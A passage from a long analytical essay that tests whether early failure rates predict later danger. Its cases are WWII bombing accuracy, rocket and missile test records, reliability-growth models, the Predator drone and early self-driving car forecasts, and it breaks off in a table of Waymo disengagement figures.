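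Progress was uneven. Most of the 26 raids on Germany that the Pathfinders led in the period shown were no better than the command's scientists would have expected without them, and in bad weather the bombers did not find the target. The greatest gains came after the Allies had landed in France and could put ground stations on the Continent. In attacks on oil refineries in the Ruhr, half of the bombs then fell within 500 yards of the centre of the target. Weaker German defences and the return of daylight raids in 1944 also contributed to the 95% figure.

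Still, a circle with a three-mile radius has only about a third of the area of Butt's circle, so accuracy improved more than the rise from 33% to 95% suggests. The assumption that bombing would remain inaccurate would have proved wrong within about three and a half years.

The cameras were important because the command could not fix a fault its crews did not know they had. There is little sign of improvement until 1941, and some of the command's decisions made it harder to improve. In April 1941 it cut the final stage of crew training to six weeks, partly because it had to supply so many men to other theatres. After the Butt report, it had a permanent section of scientists who compared photographs from each raid and tested the effect of every new device. Each large raid also gave them hundreds of trials in a single night, far more than airship engineers could get in a decade.

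### Accuracy, tonnage and deaths

Bomber Command dropped about 32,000 tons of bombs in 1941, 46,000 in 1942, 157,000 in 1943 and 526,000 in 1944. The figures for German deaths are much rougher. Air raids killed a few thousand civilians a year in 1941 and 1942, and something like 100,000 in 1943.

Between 1941 and 1943, tonnage rose fivefold while deaths rose perhaps twentyfold or more. American bombers joined the offensive in 1943, but they caused only a small part of that increase. The greater tonnage therefore explains only part of the rise in deaths. The British were also getting a greater share of their bombs onto towns and aiming at towns more often.

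British bomb tonnage more than tripled in 1944 and accuracy improved again, but German deaths rose far less than tonnage because of the choice of targets. Bomber Command spent much of the year attacking French railways, coastal guns and other targets connected with the invasion, and later oil plants.

Individual raids help to separate the causes further. Lübeck, an old port on the Baltic, was on the February 1942 list largely because it would burn easily. On 28 March 1942, 234 aircraft set out for it in clear moonlight with about 300 tons of bombs. They killed 312 people and made 15,000 homeless, and over 90% of the buildings they destroyed or badly damaged were residential. Although the force was small and poorly equipped, it killed about one person per ton of bombs because the town was easy to find, lightly defended and built of timber.

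Two raids on Hamburg in July 1943 come close to a natural experiment. On the night of 24 July, 728 aircraft dropped about 2,300 tons of bombs and killed roughly 1,500 people. Three nights later, almost exactly the same number of aircraft dropped almost the same tonnage. The Pathfinders' markers fell about two miles east of the intended point, but they fell close together, over crowded working-class districts, in hot and dry weather. The fires joined into a firestorm that killed most of the 37,000 or so people who died in that series of raids (estimates vary by several thousand either way), or around 15 people for every ton of bombs dropped that night.

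Scale and policy were the same on both nights, and the markers were in the wrong place on the deadlier one. Much of the difference came from the weather, the kind of district hit, and how close together the bombs fell. Bombers could drop their bombs close together and still miss the target, and for starting fires, concentration mattered more than accuracy. The command's scientists had first recommended sending bombers over in a dense stream to reduce losses to night fighters, but the stream also gave firefighters less time.

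These raids were exceptional. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) states that all Allied air forces together dropped 1.36 million tons of bombs inside Germany. Estimates of the civilians killed range from about 300,000 to 600,000, or one death for every two to five tons.

### Forecasts of air attack and the dispute over results

Before the war, most official forecasters overestimated the danger of bombing, whereas the argument from present errors underestimates it. In 1937 British planners expected that 60 days of German bombing might kill 600,000 people. They assumed that each ton of bombs would kill or injure 50 people, a figure drawn mainly from the aeroplane raids on London in the First World War rather than the less deadly airship raids. German air attacks, including flying bombs and V-2 rockets, killed about 60,000 British civilians in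 the entire war.

Churchill reminded Portal of this in October 1941. He wrote that the authorities had provided 750,000 hospital beds (250,000 in his memoirs) for air-raid casualties and had never needed more than 6,000. He thought the exaggerated picture of air-raid damage had helped persuade Britain's leaders to abandon Czechoslovakia in 1938. The Air Staff admitted that its pre-war estimates had been largely "crystal gazing".

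Someone who said in 1938 that bombers missed too often to destroy a country in two months would have been right, and better informed than the government. But inaccuracy was only part of the reason the government overestimated the danger. Its planners also expected Germany to drop far more bombs than it did.

The military value of the British offensive is still disputed. Webster and Frankland conclude that German morale did not collapse as hoped, and that armaments production grew rapidly throughout 1943, by much more than the bombing destroyed. An early sign of this came at Rostock, where four raids in April 1942 wrecked 70% of the old town but the Heinkel aircraft works was back at full output within three days. In *Fire and Fury*, Randall Hansen calls the British campaign immoral and ineffective, but a reviewer in the Bomber Command Museum Archives rejects that verdict as sensationalised.

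Ehlers (2005), in *BDA*, is more favourable to the bombers and argues that the later campaigns against railways and oil were decisive for the Allied victory. Those campaigns depended on hitting specific yards and plants, which the night bombers of 1941 could seldom do. The historians' disagreement is therefore compatible with the view that poor accuracy severely limited what Britain could achieve early on. The bombing was also expensive. Britain put 40 to 50% of its war production into its air forces as a whole, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*.

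The harm assumption therefore holds for the RAF's original purpose. As long as crews missed by miles, German aircraft factories and oil plants were fairly safe from them. It also held for German civilians for a while, since so many bombs fell in fields. But it depends on people who keep missing either giving up or continuing to miss the same targets. The RAF instead chose targets it could hit, which were the places where people lived, and it kept bombing them after its accuracy improved. In February 1945, crews who could by then hit an oil refinery burned the centre of Dresden and killed about 25,000 people. An observer could have learned a good deal from the 1941 error rate about whether Britain could put a German factory out of action that year, but very little about how many people Britain would go on to kill.

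## Rockets and ballistic missiles

Launching a large rocket is an extreme example of a chained task. The engines, pumps, valves, guidance and structure must all work together for several minutes, and nobody can repair them in flight, so new rockets often fail. These failures are easy to count because each one is expensive and hard to miss.

### Early and later success rates

Germany's V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. A ballistic missile's engine burns briefly, and the missile then coasts to its target. German engineers attempted 14 V-2 launches between June 1942 and March 1943. Five missiles flew more than 60 miles, and the other nine went less than ten miles. From April to July 1943, 11 out of 17 flew more than 60 miles, not counting one flight of unknown range.

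Then the testers began firing over land in Poland and found that many rockets burst in the air, a fault they had apparently missed while the rockets were falling into the Baltic. Of 86 attempts between 20 April and 30 May 1944, 27 failed early or went astray, and 47 ended in an air burst, usually after the rocket had flown most of the way. Only 12 rockets reached the ground in one piece. Engineers put temperature sensors in the noses to find the cause of the bursts.

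Germany began firing V-2s at London in September 1944. Encyclopedia Astronautica's *V-2* lists 169 failures out of 1,359 fired, or about 12%. The failure rate may have been higher, since the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen* gives only 1,115 hits on England, which would be about four in five of those fired.

The Atlas was the first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Its first version made eight test flights in 1957 and 1958, and four succeeded, according to *Lockheed Martin (General Dynamics) SLV-3/SB-1/SB-2 Atlas*. In the first half of 1959 the US Air Force tested eight more missiles. *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*, a history of the unit that launched them, rates only two of those flights as highly successful. Three of the eight were the first missiles of the new D series, and all three exploded within three minutes.

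The tests in July went well, and at the end of October the Air Force put its first nuclear-armed Atlas on alert. The missile was still so unreliable that in November 1960 the Air Force began a nine-month programme of fixes called Golden Ram. According to the San Diego Air and Space Museum, the programme counted as a success only after five launches in a row succeeded, the last two without help from the manufacturer. Decades later the Atlas II, a satellite launcher descended from the missile, flew 63 times without a failure.

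SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, lost the first three of its small Falcon 1 rockets between 2006 and 2008. Griessel (2026) lists the causes in *How Many SpaceX Launches Have Been Completed?* A fuel leak started a fire on the first flight, an engine shut down early on the second, and a timing error made the two stages collide on the third. The fourth flight reached orbit.

The company's larger Falcon 9 did well from the start, with 18 full successes in its first 20 flights. By 30 November 2026 it and its three-core version, the Falcon Heavy, had flown 701 more times, with 700 full successes. The exception was a launch in July 2024 that left its satellites in too low an orbit. These counts exclude a rocket that exploded on the pad in 2016 during preparations for a test firing. SpaceX claimed a success rate above 99% in the prospectus for its stock market listing (Fortune, 2026).

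The N1 rocket was meant to take Soviet cosmonauts to the Moon. It flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and each time it failed while the first stage was still burning. That stage had 30 engines, and the Soviet programme had not built a stand on which to fire them all together. Engineers also couldn't test each engine before a flight, because it could run only once, so they fired a sample from each batch and flew the rest untested. The second N1 fell back and wrecked its launch pad. The fourth flew for 107 seconds and failed seconds before its first stage was due to finish burning. Two more rockets with better engines were nearly ready when the government halted the programme in 1974.

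| Programme | Early record | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| V-2 | 5 of 14 test launches passed 60 miles | Roughly 80 to 88% of those fired at London |
| Atlas | 2 of 8 tests highly successful, first half of 1959 | 63 of 63 for the Atlas II |
| SpaceX | 0 of 3 for the Falcon 1 | 700 of the last 701 for the Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy |
| North Korea's longer-range missiles | 1 of 8 for the Musudan, 2016 | 6 of 9 for three newer missiles, 2017 |
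| N1 | 0 of 4 | None |

The standards differ from row to row, and three of the later records are for different rockets than the early ones. The Falcon 9, for example, shared its engine family and many of its engineers with the Falcon 1, but it never had a 100% failure rate itself.

The table also depends on which programs kept their funding. SpaceX had money for about one more launch after its third failure. If the fourth Falcon 1 had failed too, the company might well have closed, and its record would look like the N1's. Nobody knows whether a fifth N1 would have worked. The N1's record supports the view that a rocket which keeps failing may never become useful, but the record ends where it does partly because the Soviet government stopped paying for the program.

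### How reliability grows

Engineers who develop complex machines expect early failures, and since the 1960s they have had a way to describe how quickly the failures should become rarer. J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, collected test data on several complicated aircraft accessories. For each one, he calculated the average time between failures by dividing the total running time so far by the number of failures so far. When he plotted this average against total running time on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line.

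A straight line on such a plot is a power law. If N(T) is the number of failures in the first T hours of testing, Duane's model is

T / N(T) = k × T^α

Here k sets the starting level and the exponent α sets the rate of improvement. If α is zero, the machine never improves. If α is 0.4, ten times as much testing multiplies the average interval by 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

Suppose a machine fails 10 times in its first 100 hours, and α is 0.4:

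| Hours of testing | Failures so far | Average hours between failures so far | Hours between failures now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 25 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 158 | 63 | 105 |

The last column is higher because the average still includes the bad early days. It comes from dividing the average by 1 − α. The returns also diminish. To make the interval ten times as long as it was at 100 hours, the engineers need 10^2.5, or about 316, times as much testing. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, explains why. The commonest faults appear first, and the engineers then have to wait longer and longer for the rare ones. (Forecasters use a similar power law for the fall in a technology's cost as production grows.)

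In the 1970s Larry Crow, a statistician at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned Duane's line into a probability model. In the Crow-AMSAA version, failures arrive at random, but the expected number by time t is

m(t) = λ × t^β

and the failure rate at time t is λ × β × t^(β − 1). The exponent β equals 1 − α, so the example above has a β of 0.6. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. At exactly 1 the machine is not changing, and above 1 it is getting worse. An engineer can estimate β from the times of the failures and calculate how uncertain the estimate is, which Duane's plot didn't allow. As the National Academies describe, such models help engineers to plan tests, to track progress and to project reliability beyond the tests they have run.

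As with aircraft, the projection holds only if someone finds and fixes the cause of each failure. In January 1944, after a V-2 blew up three seconds after ignition, the engineer in charge of the test stand complained that they had spent a million marks to guess at something a cheap instrument could have shown them.

Testing also has to continue, which is easy for SpaceX. Its launches rose from 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, according to *SpaceX shatters its rocket launch record yet again* (2025), and most of them were paid work or served its own satellite business. The N1 averaged about one launch a year.

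Finally, the design must stay roughly the same. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a guide by a maker of reliability software, says the model tracks reliability growth within a test phase but not across phases. A redesign can introduce new faults, so growth may restart from a lower level of reliability. SpaceX had flown Falcon 9 hundreds of times when it began testing its much larger Starship in 2023, yet several early Starships exploded. Reliability can also stop improving. The NASA paper models one well-known set of 56 failures as a short burst of early failures followed by a constant low rate, rather than as the endless improvement in Duane's model.

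The persistence assumption is in effect the assumption that α is zero, so that the early failure rate continues unchanged. A single early failure rate can't show whether that is true, because the model has two unknowns, k and α. If two machines each fail 10 times in their first 100 hours, but α is zero for one and 0.4 for the other, then after 10,000 hours of testing the first will still fail every 10 hours and the second every 105. To estimate α, an observer needs the failure rate at several points in time, or some other evidence about whether engineers are finding and fixing the causes.

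### What a handful of launches can show

These models are hard to apply to rockets. According to ReliaSoft, the Crow-AMSAA model suits devices that are used only once, such as missiles, when they are reliable and have been tested many times. New missiles are usually unreliable and have been tested only a few times.

North Korea tested its Musudan missile eight times in 2016, and one test clearly succeeded. If every launch had the same chance of success, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval for that chance of 0.3% to 53%. A missile that worked half the time could have produced this record, as could one that worked once in 200 launches.

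Other short series of launches give equally imprecise estimates. The Falcon 1's three failures are compatible with any success rate up to 71%, and the N1's four with any rate up to 60%. The five straight successes that ended Golden Ram are compatible with a rate as low as 48%, and the Air Force had kept launching until it got five in a row, which makes a lucky run more likely. For the last 701 flights of the Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy, the interval is much narrower, from 99.2% to almost 100%.

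These intervals assume that the chance of success stays the same, although engineers are working to raise it. Trends are even harder to estimate from a few tests. If a missile succeeds once in its first five tests and three times in its next five, it appears to have improved much. But a missile with a constant 40% success rate would show an improvement at least that large about one time in six.

The trend over successive tests is the right measure, but there are often too few launches to establish it. Engineers therefore look beyond the number of successes to which part failed, how far the rocket got and whether the same fault came back. The N1 was perhaps improving by that standard, since its fourth flight lasted longest, although its second had been much shorter than its first. Outsiders usually see less of this detail, as the arguments over the Musudan illustrate.

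### North Korea in 2016 and 2017

The Musudan is an intermediate-range missile that North Korea developed from a Soviet submarine missile of the 1960s. Its main use would have been to threaten the American base on Guam. North Korea had probably never flown it before 2016. The first four launches, in April and May, all failed at or soon after lift-off.

John Schilling, an American aerospace engineer, assessed these failures in *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (2016), published by 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea. He thought the engineers were trying again too soon. He argued that finding and fixing the cause of a rocket failure takes at least several months, and that testing again without doing so almost guarantees another failure. He compared the Musudan with Vanguard, an American satellite launcher of the late 1950s that flew six times at roughly monthly intervals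 and succeeded once. He concluded that the failures might end the Musudan programme, but noted that North Korea's rockets almost never worked the first time and that its engineers had usually persevered and fixed them.

A few days later, *North Korea's Musudan Missile* (2016), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned against mocking the failures too early. It argued that North Korea had the time and political will to turn the Musudan into a real threat.

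On 22 June 2016 North Korea launched two more Musudan missiles. One broke up after about 150 kilometres. The other climbed more than 1,000 kilometres on a nearly vertical path that kept it clear of Japan. Klingner (2016), in *North Korea Advances Missile Threat Capabilities*, saw incremental progress in these partial successes. Schilling, in 38 North's *A Partial Success for the Musudan* (2016), called the second flight impressive for a missile that had been blowing up on the launch pad a month earlier.

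After another failure on 15 October, Schilling concluded that the Musudan could enter service sooner than he had thought in the spring, perhaps in 2017 if the engineers kept up their pace. He wrote in 38 North's *Musudan Could Be Operational Sooner Than Expected* (2016) that they were no longer repeating old failures. They had added fins to steady the missile, and they had held the latest test away from their home site and its workshops, as a military crew would have to in wartime. Such tests fail more often, but engineers learn more from them.

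Some of Schilling's readers disagreed with him in the comments, in effect over whether the conditions for reliability growth applied. One pointed out that engineers can improve a missile only if they know why it failed, and asked for any public evidence that the North Koreans were collecting flight data. He considered the Musudan a political vehicle rather than a military threat. Another, Lewis Franklin, suspected undiscovered basic design flaws, because the October missiles failed in the same way as the first four, even after the June flights. He also doubted that the fins were new. Schilling replied that North Korea had also added shielding to the launch vehicle, and that he had fairly solid grounds for thinking the engineers had learned from their mistakes.

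The sceptics turned out to be right about the Musudan. It failed again on 20 October 2016, and there has been no known test since. US intelligence put its failure rate at 88%, which matches seven failures in eight tests. Schilling's guess in the spring that the programme might be ending proved more accurate than his autumn forecast, although he had changed his view because the missile seemed to be improving.

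But North Korea was also developing other missiles. In March 2017 it fired a different engine on a test stand, and it then began flight tests of the Hwasong-12, an intermediate-range missile that used this engine. The first three tests failed in April, according to later reports from US officials. The next succeeded on 14 May, and two more missiles flew over Japan in August and September. The September flight covered about 3,700 kilometres, more than the distance to Guam. The larger Hwasong-14, an ICBM, succeeded twice in July. In November North Korea fired the Hwasong-15, which climbed almost 4,500 kilometres and, on a flatter path, could probably have reached anywhere in the continental United States. It remained uncertain whether a warhead would survive the heat of re-entry at that range.

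Schilling's earlier forecast was more accurate. In April 2016, Arms Control Today reported his view that North Korea might be ready to fly an ICBM in as little as a year. North Korea first flew one 15 months later, though it was neither of the missiles he was discussing. He had based his estimate mainly on a successful ground test of an engine. However, the Hwasong-12 succeeded about two weeks after its third failure, which is hard to reconcile with his rule that quick retries almost guarantee another failure. The ground tests may have helped its engineers fix problems faster.

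The persistence assumption therefore held for the Musudan but failed badly for North Korea's missile program as a whole. Anyone reassured by the 88% figure in late 2016 would have seen a North Korean missile fly far enough to reach Guam about ten months later. The figure covered a single design, which North Korea could abandon while keeping what it had learned. It also didn't apply to the country's other missiles at the time. NTI's *Reliability of Old vs New Missiles* found the older types very reliable. A country that is always testing new missiles will have a high overall failure rate even if its older ones are reliable.

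### A nuclear missile that works half the time

The harm assumption is further from true for nuclear missiles than for any weapon discussed so far. V-2s carried about a ton of explosive and usually missed by miles. They killed about 2,700 people in Britain, or roughly two and a half for each one that landed there. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 100,000. If a missile carrying such a bomb reached a similar city only one time in eight, it would still kill an average of 12,500 people per launch, about 5,000 times as many as a V-2. In the earlier formula for danger, the harm done by each success (S) is so large that the error rate (e) hardly matters.

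An attacker can also launch more than one. If the launches are independent, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives these chances that at least one missile works:

| Missiles launched | Each works half the time | Each works one time in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 23% |
| 5 | 97% | 49% |
| 12 | 99.98% | 80% |

North Korea's supply of warheads limited how many nuclear missiles it could launch. Schilling estimated that the country had about a thousand short- and medium-range missiles, but only a dozen or so nuclear warheads that it might be able to put on them. If it had launched a dozen missiles as unreliable as the Musudan, the chance of at least one success would have been about 80%. Even if interceptors stopped four out of every five working missiles, a dozen missiles that each work half the time would still have a 72% chance of getting at least one through.

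It is doubtful that the missiles would fail independently. If Franklin was right about an undiscovered design flaw, the same fault would probably have destroyed most of the dozen. If there is an even chance that a design has a fatal flaw, firing a dozen missiles cannot raise the chance of success above 50%, though that is still a very large risk for the people in the target city.

Franklin also asked whether Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, would put a nuclear device on a missile that usually failed within seconds of launch. A failure would waste one of his very few bombs and might scatter radioactive material over his own territory. The launch could bring devastating retaliation whether or not it succeeded. Unreliability therefore offers some protection, because it gives an attacker good reason not to start a nuclear war.

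Unreliability offers much less protection once a war has begun. Another reader thought North Korea probably had plans to put warheads on these missiles and fire them if fighting in Korea resumed, and pointed out that some might explode on the target even if most exploded on launch. An enemy who attacks such a country has to be confident that every missile will fail, and a 50% failure rate doesn't justify that confidence. The US Air Force took a similar risk when it put the first Atlas on alert in October 1959. Six of the eight tests in the first half of that year had failed to meet most of their objectives, and Golden Ram was still a year away.

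## The Predator drone

The Predator was an unmanned aircraft that first flew in 1994. Its crew controlled it from a ground station by radio or satellite. It weighed less than a small car, and a propeller at the back pushed it at about 80 knots. In the 1990s the US military flew it over Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq to send back live video of the ground. Like the Atlas missile, it entered service while it still failed often.

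In June 2000 Thomas Ehrhard, an Air Force colonel and an expert on unmanned aircraft, wrote in his doctoral thesis that drones could not take on attack missions until they were as reliable as aircraft with pilots, and that they had not come close, according to *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011). His forecast was very like the argument from present errors, though he did not claim that the unreliability would last. That same month General John Jumper, who led the Air Force's combat command, ordered engineers to put missiles on the Predator.

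### The test of October 2000

Air Force testers tried out the unarmed Predator at Indian Springs, Nevada. They collected data on breakdowns during several months of training flights, then flew two sorties to examine particular missions. Finally, they simulated a deployment in which 58 people with four aircraft tried to watch an area continuously for seven days.

The results went to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office is independent of the Air Force. It compared them with a list of requirements that the Air Force had approved in 1997:

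| Measure | Wanted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time with an aircraft on station, 400 nautical miles from base | 75% | About 60%, extrapolated from the test |
| Error in locating a target more than 10,000 feet away | Within a set limit | About twice the limit |
| Chance of recognising a tank with the infrared camera | 90% | 5% |
| Time between preventive maintenance | Longer than a flight of at least 20 hours | 19.4 hours |

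The radio the crew used to talk to others through the aircraft was also ineffective. Even mild bad weather could stop a mission, and the Predator could not take off in rain, snow, ice, frost or fog. Weather grounded it three times during the test, and the testers lost the use of the range for a day, so they flew only about half their planned hours.

DOT&E's 1998 assessment, *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, covers the missions that commanders requested in Europe in 1996 and 1997. Weather affected nearly half of these missions, and system failures affected another 12%. By the end of 1997, the aircraft averaged about 36 hours between failures serious enough to affect a mission. Reliability had improved quickly in the first few months but barely improved after that.

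A long flight is a chained task in which the steps are hours. If a failure is equally likely in every hour, the chance of getting through t hours without one is

e^(−t/36)

For a 10.9-hour flight, the average at the time, this gives 74%, the same as the share of missions that crews actually completed when weather did not interfere. For the 25-hour missions the Air Force wanted, it gives just under 50%.

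In September 2001 DOT&E reported that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable". The Air Force's own testers had called it effective, though with "limitations and difficulties", and suitable despite its breakdowns. Inside Defense reported the split that autumn. The two groups agreed on the defects but not on how much they mattered. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) also explains why commanders liked an aircraft that had done so badly. Crews in the field knew its limits, flew it within them, and had found ways around many of its faults.

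### From camera to weapon

The first step towards arming the Predator came during the Kosovo war in 1999. Its camera could find a Serbian tank, but controllers then had to describe the surrounding hills and buildings to a pilot who could not see the video. Big Safari, an Air Force office that buys and modifies equipment quickly, had three weeks to add a laser designator, which shines a spot on the target for a bomb or missile to home in on. The laser worked on its first test over a bombing range, but when the Predator landed, its front wheel collapsed and the laser turret hit the runway. The team fitted another turret to another aircraft and took the system to the Balkans a few weeks later.

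Big Safari chose to arm the Predator with the Hellfire, an anti-tank missile for helicopters. It weighed only 100 pounds, and the manufacturer had already built thousands. Nobody knew whether firing one would bring down such a flimsy aircraft, so for the first shot, in January 2001, the team chained the Predator to a concrete pad. The Predator fired one in flight the following month. Of 16 missiles fired in tests, 12 hit old tanks directly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002). The missile did worse against a mock-up of a house that Osama bin Laden used in Afghanistan. It went through the wall and buried itself in the floor, and people inside might well have survived. DOT&E saw none of these results, because the Air Force maintained that the work was only an experiment.

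On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a crew in the car park of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in Virginia fired a Hellfire missile from a Predator near Kandahar. It destroyed a vehicle and killed two men, probably bodyguards of the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. In November, missiles from a CIA Predator helped to destroy an al-Qaeda leadership compound near Kabul. Predators also sent live video to AC-130 gunships so that their crews could open fire as soon as they arrived. Some of the deaths that Predators contributed to are therefore recorded under other aircraft.

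The test report had leaked by then, and CounterPunch's *Flying Blind* (2001) concluded that the Predator posed little danger, joking that its incompetence must help bin Laden sleep more soundly. The article appeared on 30 October, more than three weeks after the first strike. Predators had probably filmed bin Laden twice in September 2000. He survived because they carried no missiles and commanders could not arrange a strike from elsewhere in time.

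### Crashes and flying hours

The testers were right about the aircraft. In the six months to early February 2002, the Air Force lost at least seven Predators over Iraq and Afghanistan, about one in eight of those it owned, according to AccessWDUN's *Pilotless spy plane plagued by shortcomings, despite Afghan successes* (2002). That count includes any that the enemy shot down, but ice on the wings, which the testers had warned about, caused two of the first three crashes in the Afghan campaign.

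The accident rate then fell a long way, though the available figures don't all count the same thing:

| Period | What the figure counts | Number per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s to about 2002, original model | Serious accidents | 43 |
| Fiscal years 2001 to 2005 | Aircraft lost | 14.2 |
| 2009 to about 2013 | Serious accidents | 4.8 |

The first figure comes from a 2003 Pentagon reliability study and the last from a 2014 Washington Post investigation. For comparison, the Air Force lost 3.0 of its piloted U-2 spy planes per 100,000 flight hours in the five years to 2005. An officer at the Predator's home base told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the drone's accident rate was falling faster than the F-16 fighter's had fallen when the F-16 fleet was growing.

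Predators took about ten years to fly their first 100,000 hours. By the time that officer spoke, they were flying about 150,000 hours a year. He gave the accident rate as 6.6 per 100,000 hours, or roughly ten accidents a year at that pace. He complained that people saw so many crashes and concluded the aircraft were "falling out of the sky", when the fleet was just flying far more than before. According to Smithsonian Magazine, nearly half of all Predators had been in a serious accident by 2014. The Air Force kept using them until March 2018, when it held a retirement ceremony that Thompson describes in *Sun setting the MQ-1 Predator*.

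The persistence assumption was wrong about the Predator, because the drone became more reliable. But that improvement doesn't explain how it became a weapon. It was already being used to kill people in 2001, when its accident rate was several times higher than a decade later.

### Why the verdict was a poor guide to lethality

The Predator failed DOT&E's requirement for continuous battlefield surveillance, but the same performance would be good enough for an occasional strike on a particular person. A strike requires only one aircraft in the right place for a few minutes, with a working camera and laser. Suppose a Predator is overhead 60% of the time, as in the test, and the target comes into the open on three separate days. If the chances are independent, the probability that the aircraft will be there on at least one of those days is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

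The laser also made one of the worst test results, the error in target coordinates, less important. Such an error is serious if the Predator has to tell another aircraft where to bomb, but a Hellfire needs no precise coordinates because it flies to the spot where the operator is pointing the laser.

The Predator's accident rate was also easier to accept because no pilot was on board. At 43 serious accidents per 100,000 hours, a 20-hour flight has less than a 1% chance of ending in one. But a pilot who flew an aircraft with that accident rate for 300 hours a year would have about a 72% chance of at least one serious accident in ten years, and few air forces would accept that. When a Predator crashed, the loss was an aircraft worth roughly $2.5 million to $3.7 million. (CounterPunch gave the price as $25 million, which bought four aircraft and a ground station.) DOT&E had called the Predator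 "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, in its 1998 assessment. Eric Miller of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accepted that not losing a pilot was a strong argument in the Predator's favor, but objected that Predators were becoming more expensive and that nobody had really intended them to be disposable.

Eliot Cohen, a scholar of military affairs, blamed the test office, DOT&E. *Transforming the Pentagon*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his argument, calls the office "perfection-oriented" and says it rejected a drone that was succeeding in Afghanistan. This is a little unfair. DOT&E judged the Predator against requirements the Air Force had written, and it acknowledged that the drone was useful in some conditions. The mistake was to treat its verdict as a forecast of how much harm the aircraft could do, especially when the Air Force was already changing the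 aircraft's role.

A later test shows that an aircraft can break down often and still be effective at destroying targets. The Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, was meant from the start to attack. DOT&E's *MQ-9 Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*, from 2009, rates it effective in the "killer role". In the test, 24 of 27 Hellfires and 29 of 35 laser-guided bombs destroyed their targets. Yet the Reaper averaged 32.8 hours between critical failures, against a requirement of 500. That is no better than the Predator's 36 hours in 1997, although the two definitions of failure may differ. This time DOT&E called the aircraft suitable. It thought 500 hours unachievable and advised the Air Force to choose a more realistic number. Crews reported that the failures had not stopped them from doing their missions.

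The Predator was slow and easy to see on radar, and its cameras worked best from about 10,000 feet, within range of most anti-aircraft fire. The Taliban had few weapons that could shoot it down. These weaknesses would have mattered more against a country with modern air defences, and there the harm assumption might have held quite well.

### Hitting a target and choosing one

In the earlier formula for danger, the Predator had a high error rate (e), but its failures did very little harm to people (F). *War zones* (2014), The Philadelphia Inquirer's shortened version of the Post investigation, reports that the US military had more than 400 major accidents with large drones between 2001 and 2014. The drones hit houses, roads, runways and, in one case, a transport plane in mid-air, but killed nobody. This was partly luck. In 2008 a pilot who had lost control of a Predator could see only tents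 on his screen, and the drone crashed into an American base in Afghanistan.

A drone's reliability as an aircraft has almost no bearing on whether a strike kills the right person. Even the Reaper's hit rates show only that its weapons reached the targets the testers had picked. In February 2010 a Predator crew followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for several hours. The aircraft flew without trouble throughout, but the crew mistook the passengers, who were villagers, for Taliban fighters, and American helicopters killed as many as 23 of them. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* blames the poor quality of the Predator's video, while the US Army's investigation also criticised the crew's inaccurate reports.

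Nobody has a reliable total for civilians killed by Predators alone. One of the most careful counts covers Pakistan, where the CIA used both Predators and Reapers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a newsroom in London, recorded 430 strikes there between 2004 and 2018 and estimated that they killed between 2,515 and 4,026 people, of whom 424 to 969 were civilians. The ranges are wide because the strikes were in remote areas, the bureau relied largely on press reports, and American officials seldom confirmed details. Even the highest total is far below the number of people who died in the bombing of Hamburg on a single night in July 1943, so the Predator was less deadly than a bomber fleet. But its crashes did little to protect the people its crews targeted or those they mistook for targets.

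## Self-driving cars

The US Air Force could tolerate the Predator's crashes because they killed none of its own people, but a self-driving car fails on a public street, among people who never agreed to the risk. By 2010 Google had cars that could handle most ordinary driving while a person sat ready to take the wheel. Members of the public couldn't ride in one with nobody at the wheel until ten years later, and then only in Phoenix, Arizona. Here the early errors correctly predicted a long delay, and the cars did little harm in the meantime.

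### Forecasts of driverless cars by 2020

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence, according to an article that the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes on his blog. By 2019 Urmson expected them to spread gradually over 30 to 50 years.

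In May 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) recalls being excited by the news because he already thought large-scale commercial use was close. Waymo never put close to that many minivans on the road. A year later, as Brooks noted at the time, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million cars on the road in 2020 that could drive without anybody paying attention. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, offered to eat the cars if a million Tesla robotaxis were running by then, and Brooks said he would join him. Tesla did not reach that number.

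Most of these forecasts came from people with cars or shares to sell. In *Self driving car bets*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who made several bets on the subject, disputes the common story that people were wildly overoptimistic. As he remembers it, investors were willing to gamble on a speculative technology, but most experts thought it unlikely to be ready by 2023. He also thinks luck played a large part in the timing. The pandemic, for example, set back the whole ride-hailing business.

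### Counting disengagements

The best-known early measure came from California, which required companies to report every *disengagement*, meaning an occasion in a road test when the software gave up control or the safety driver took over. Google and then Waymo reported these figures:

| Reporting year | Test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (14 months) | 424,000 | 341 | about 1,200 |
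| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | about 5,100 |
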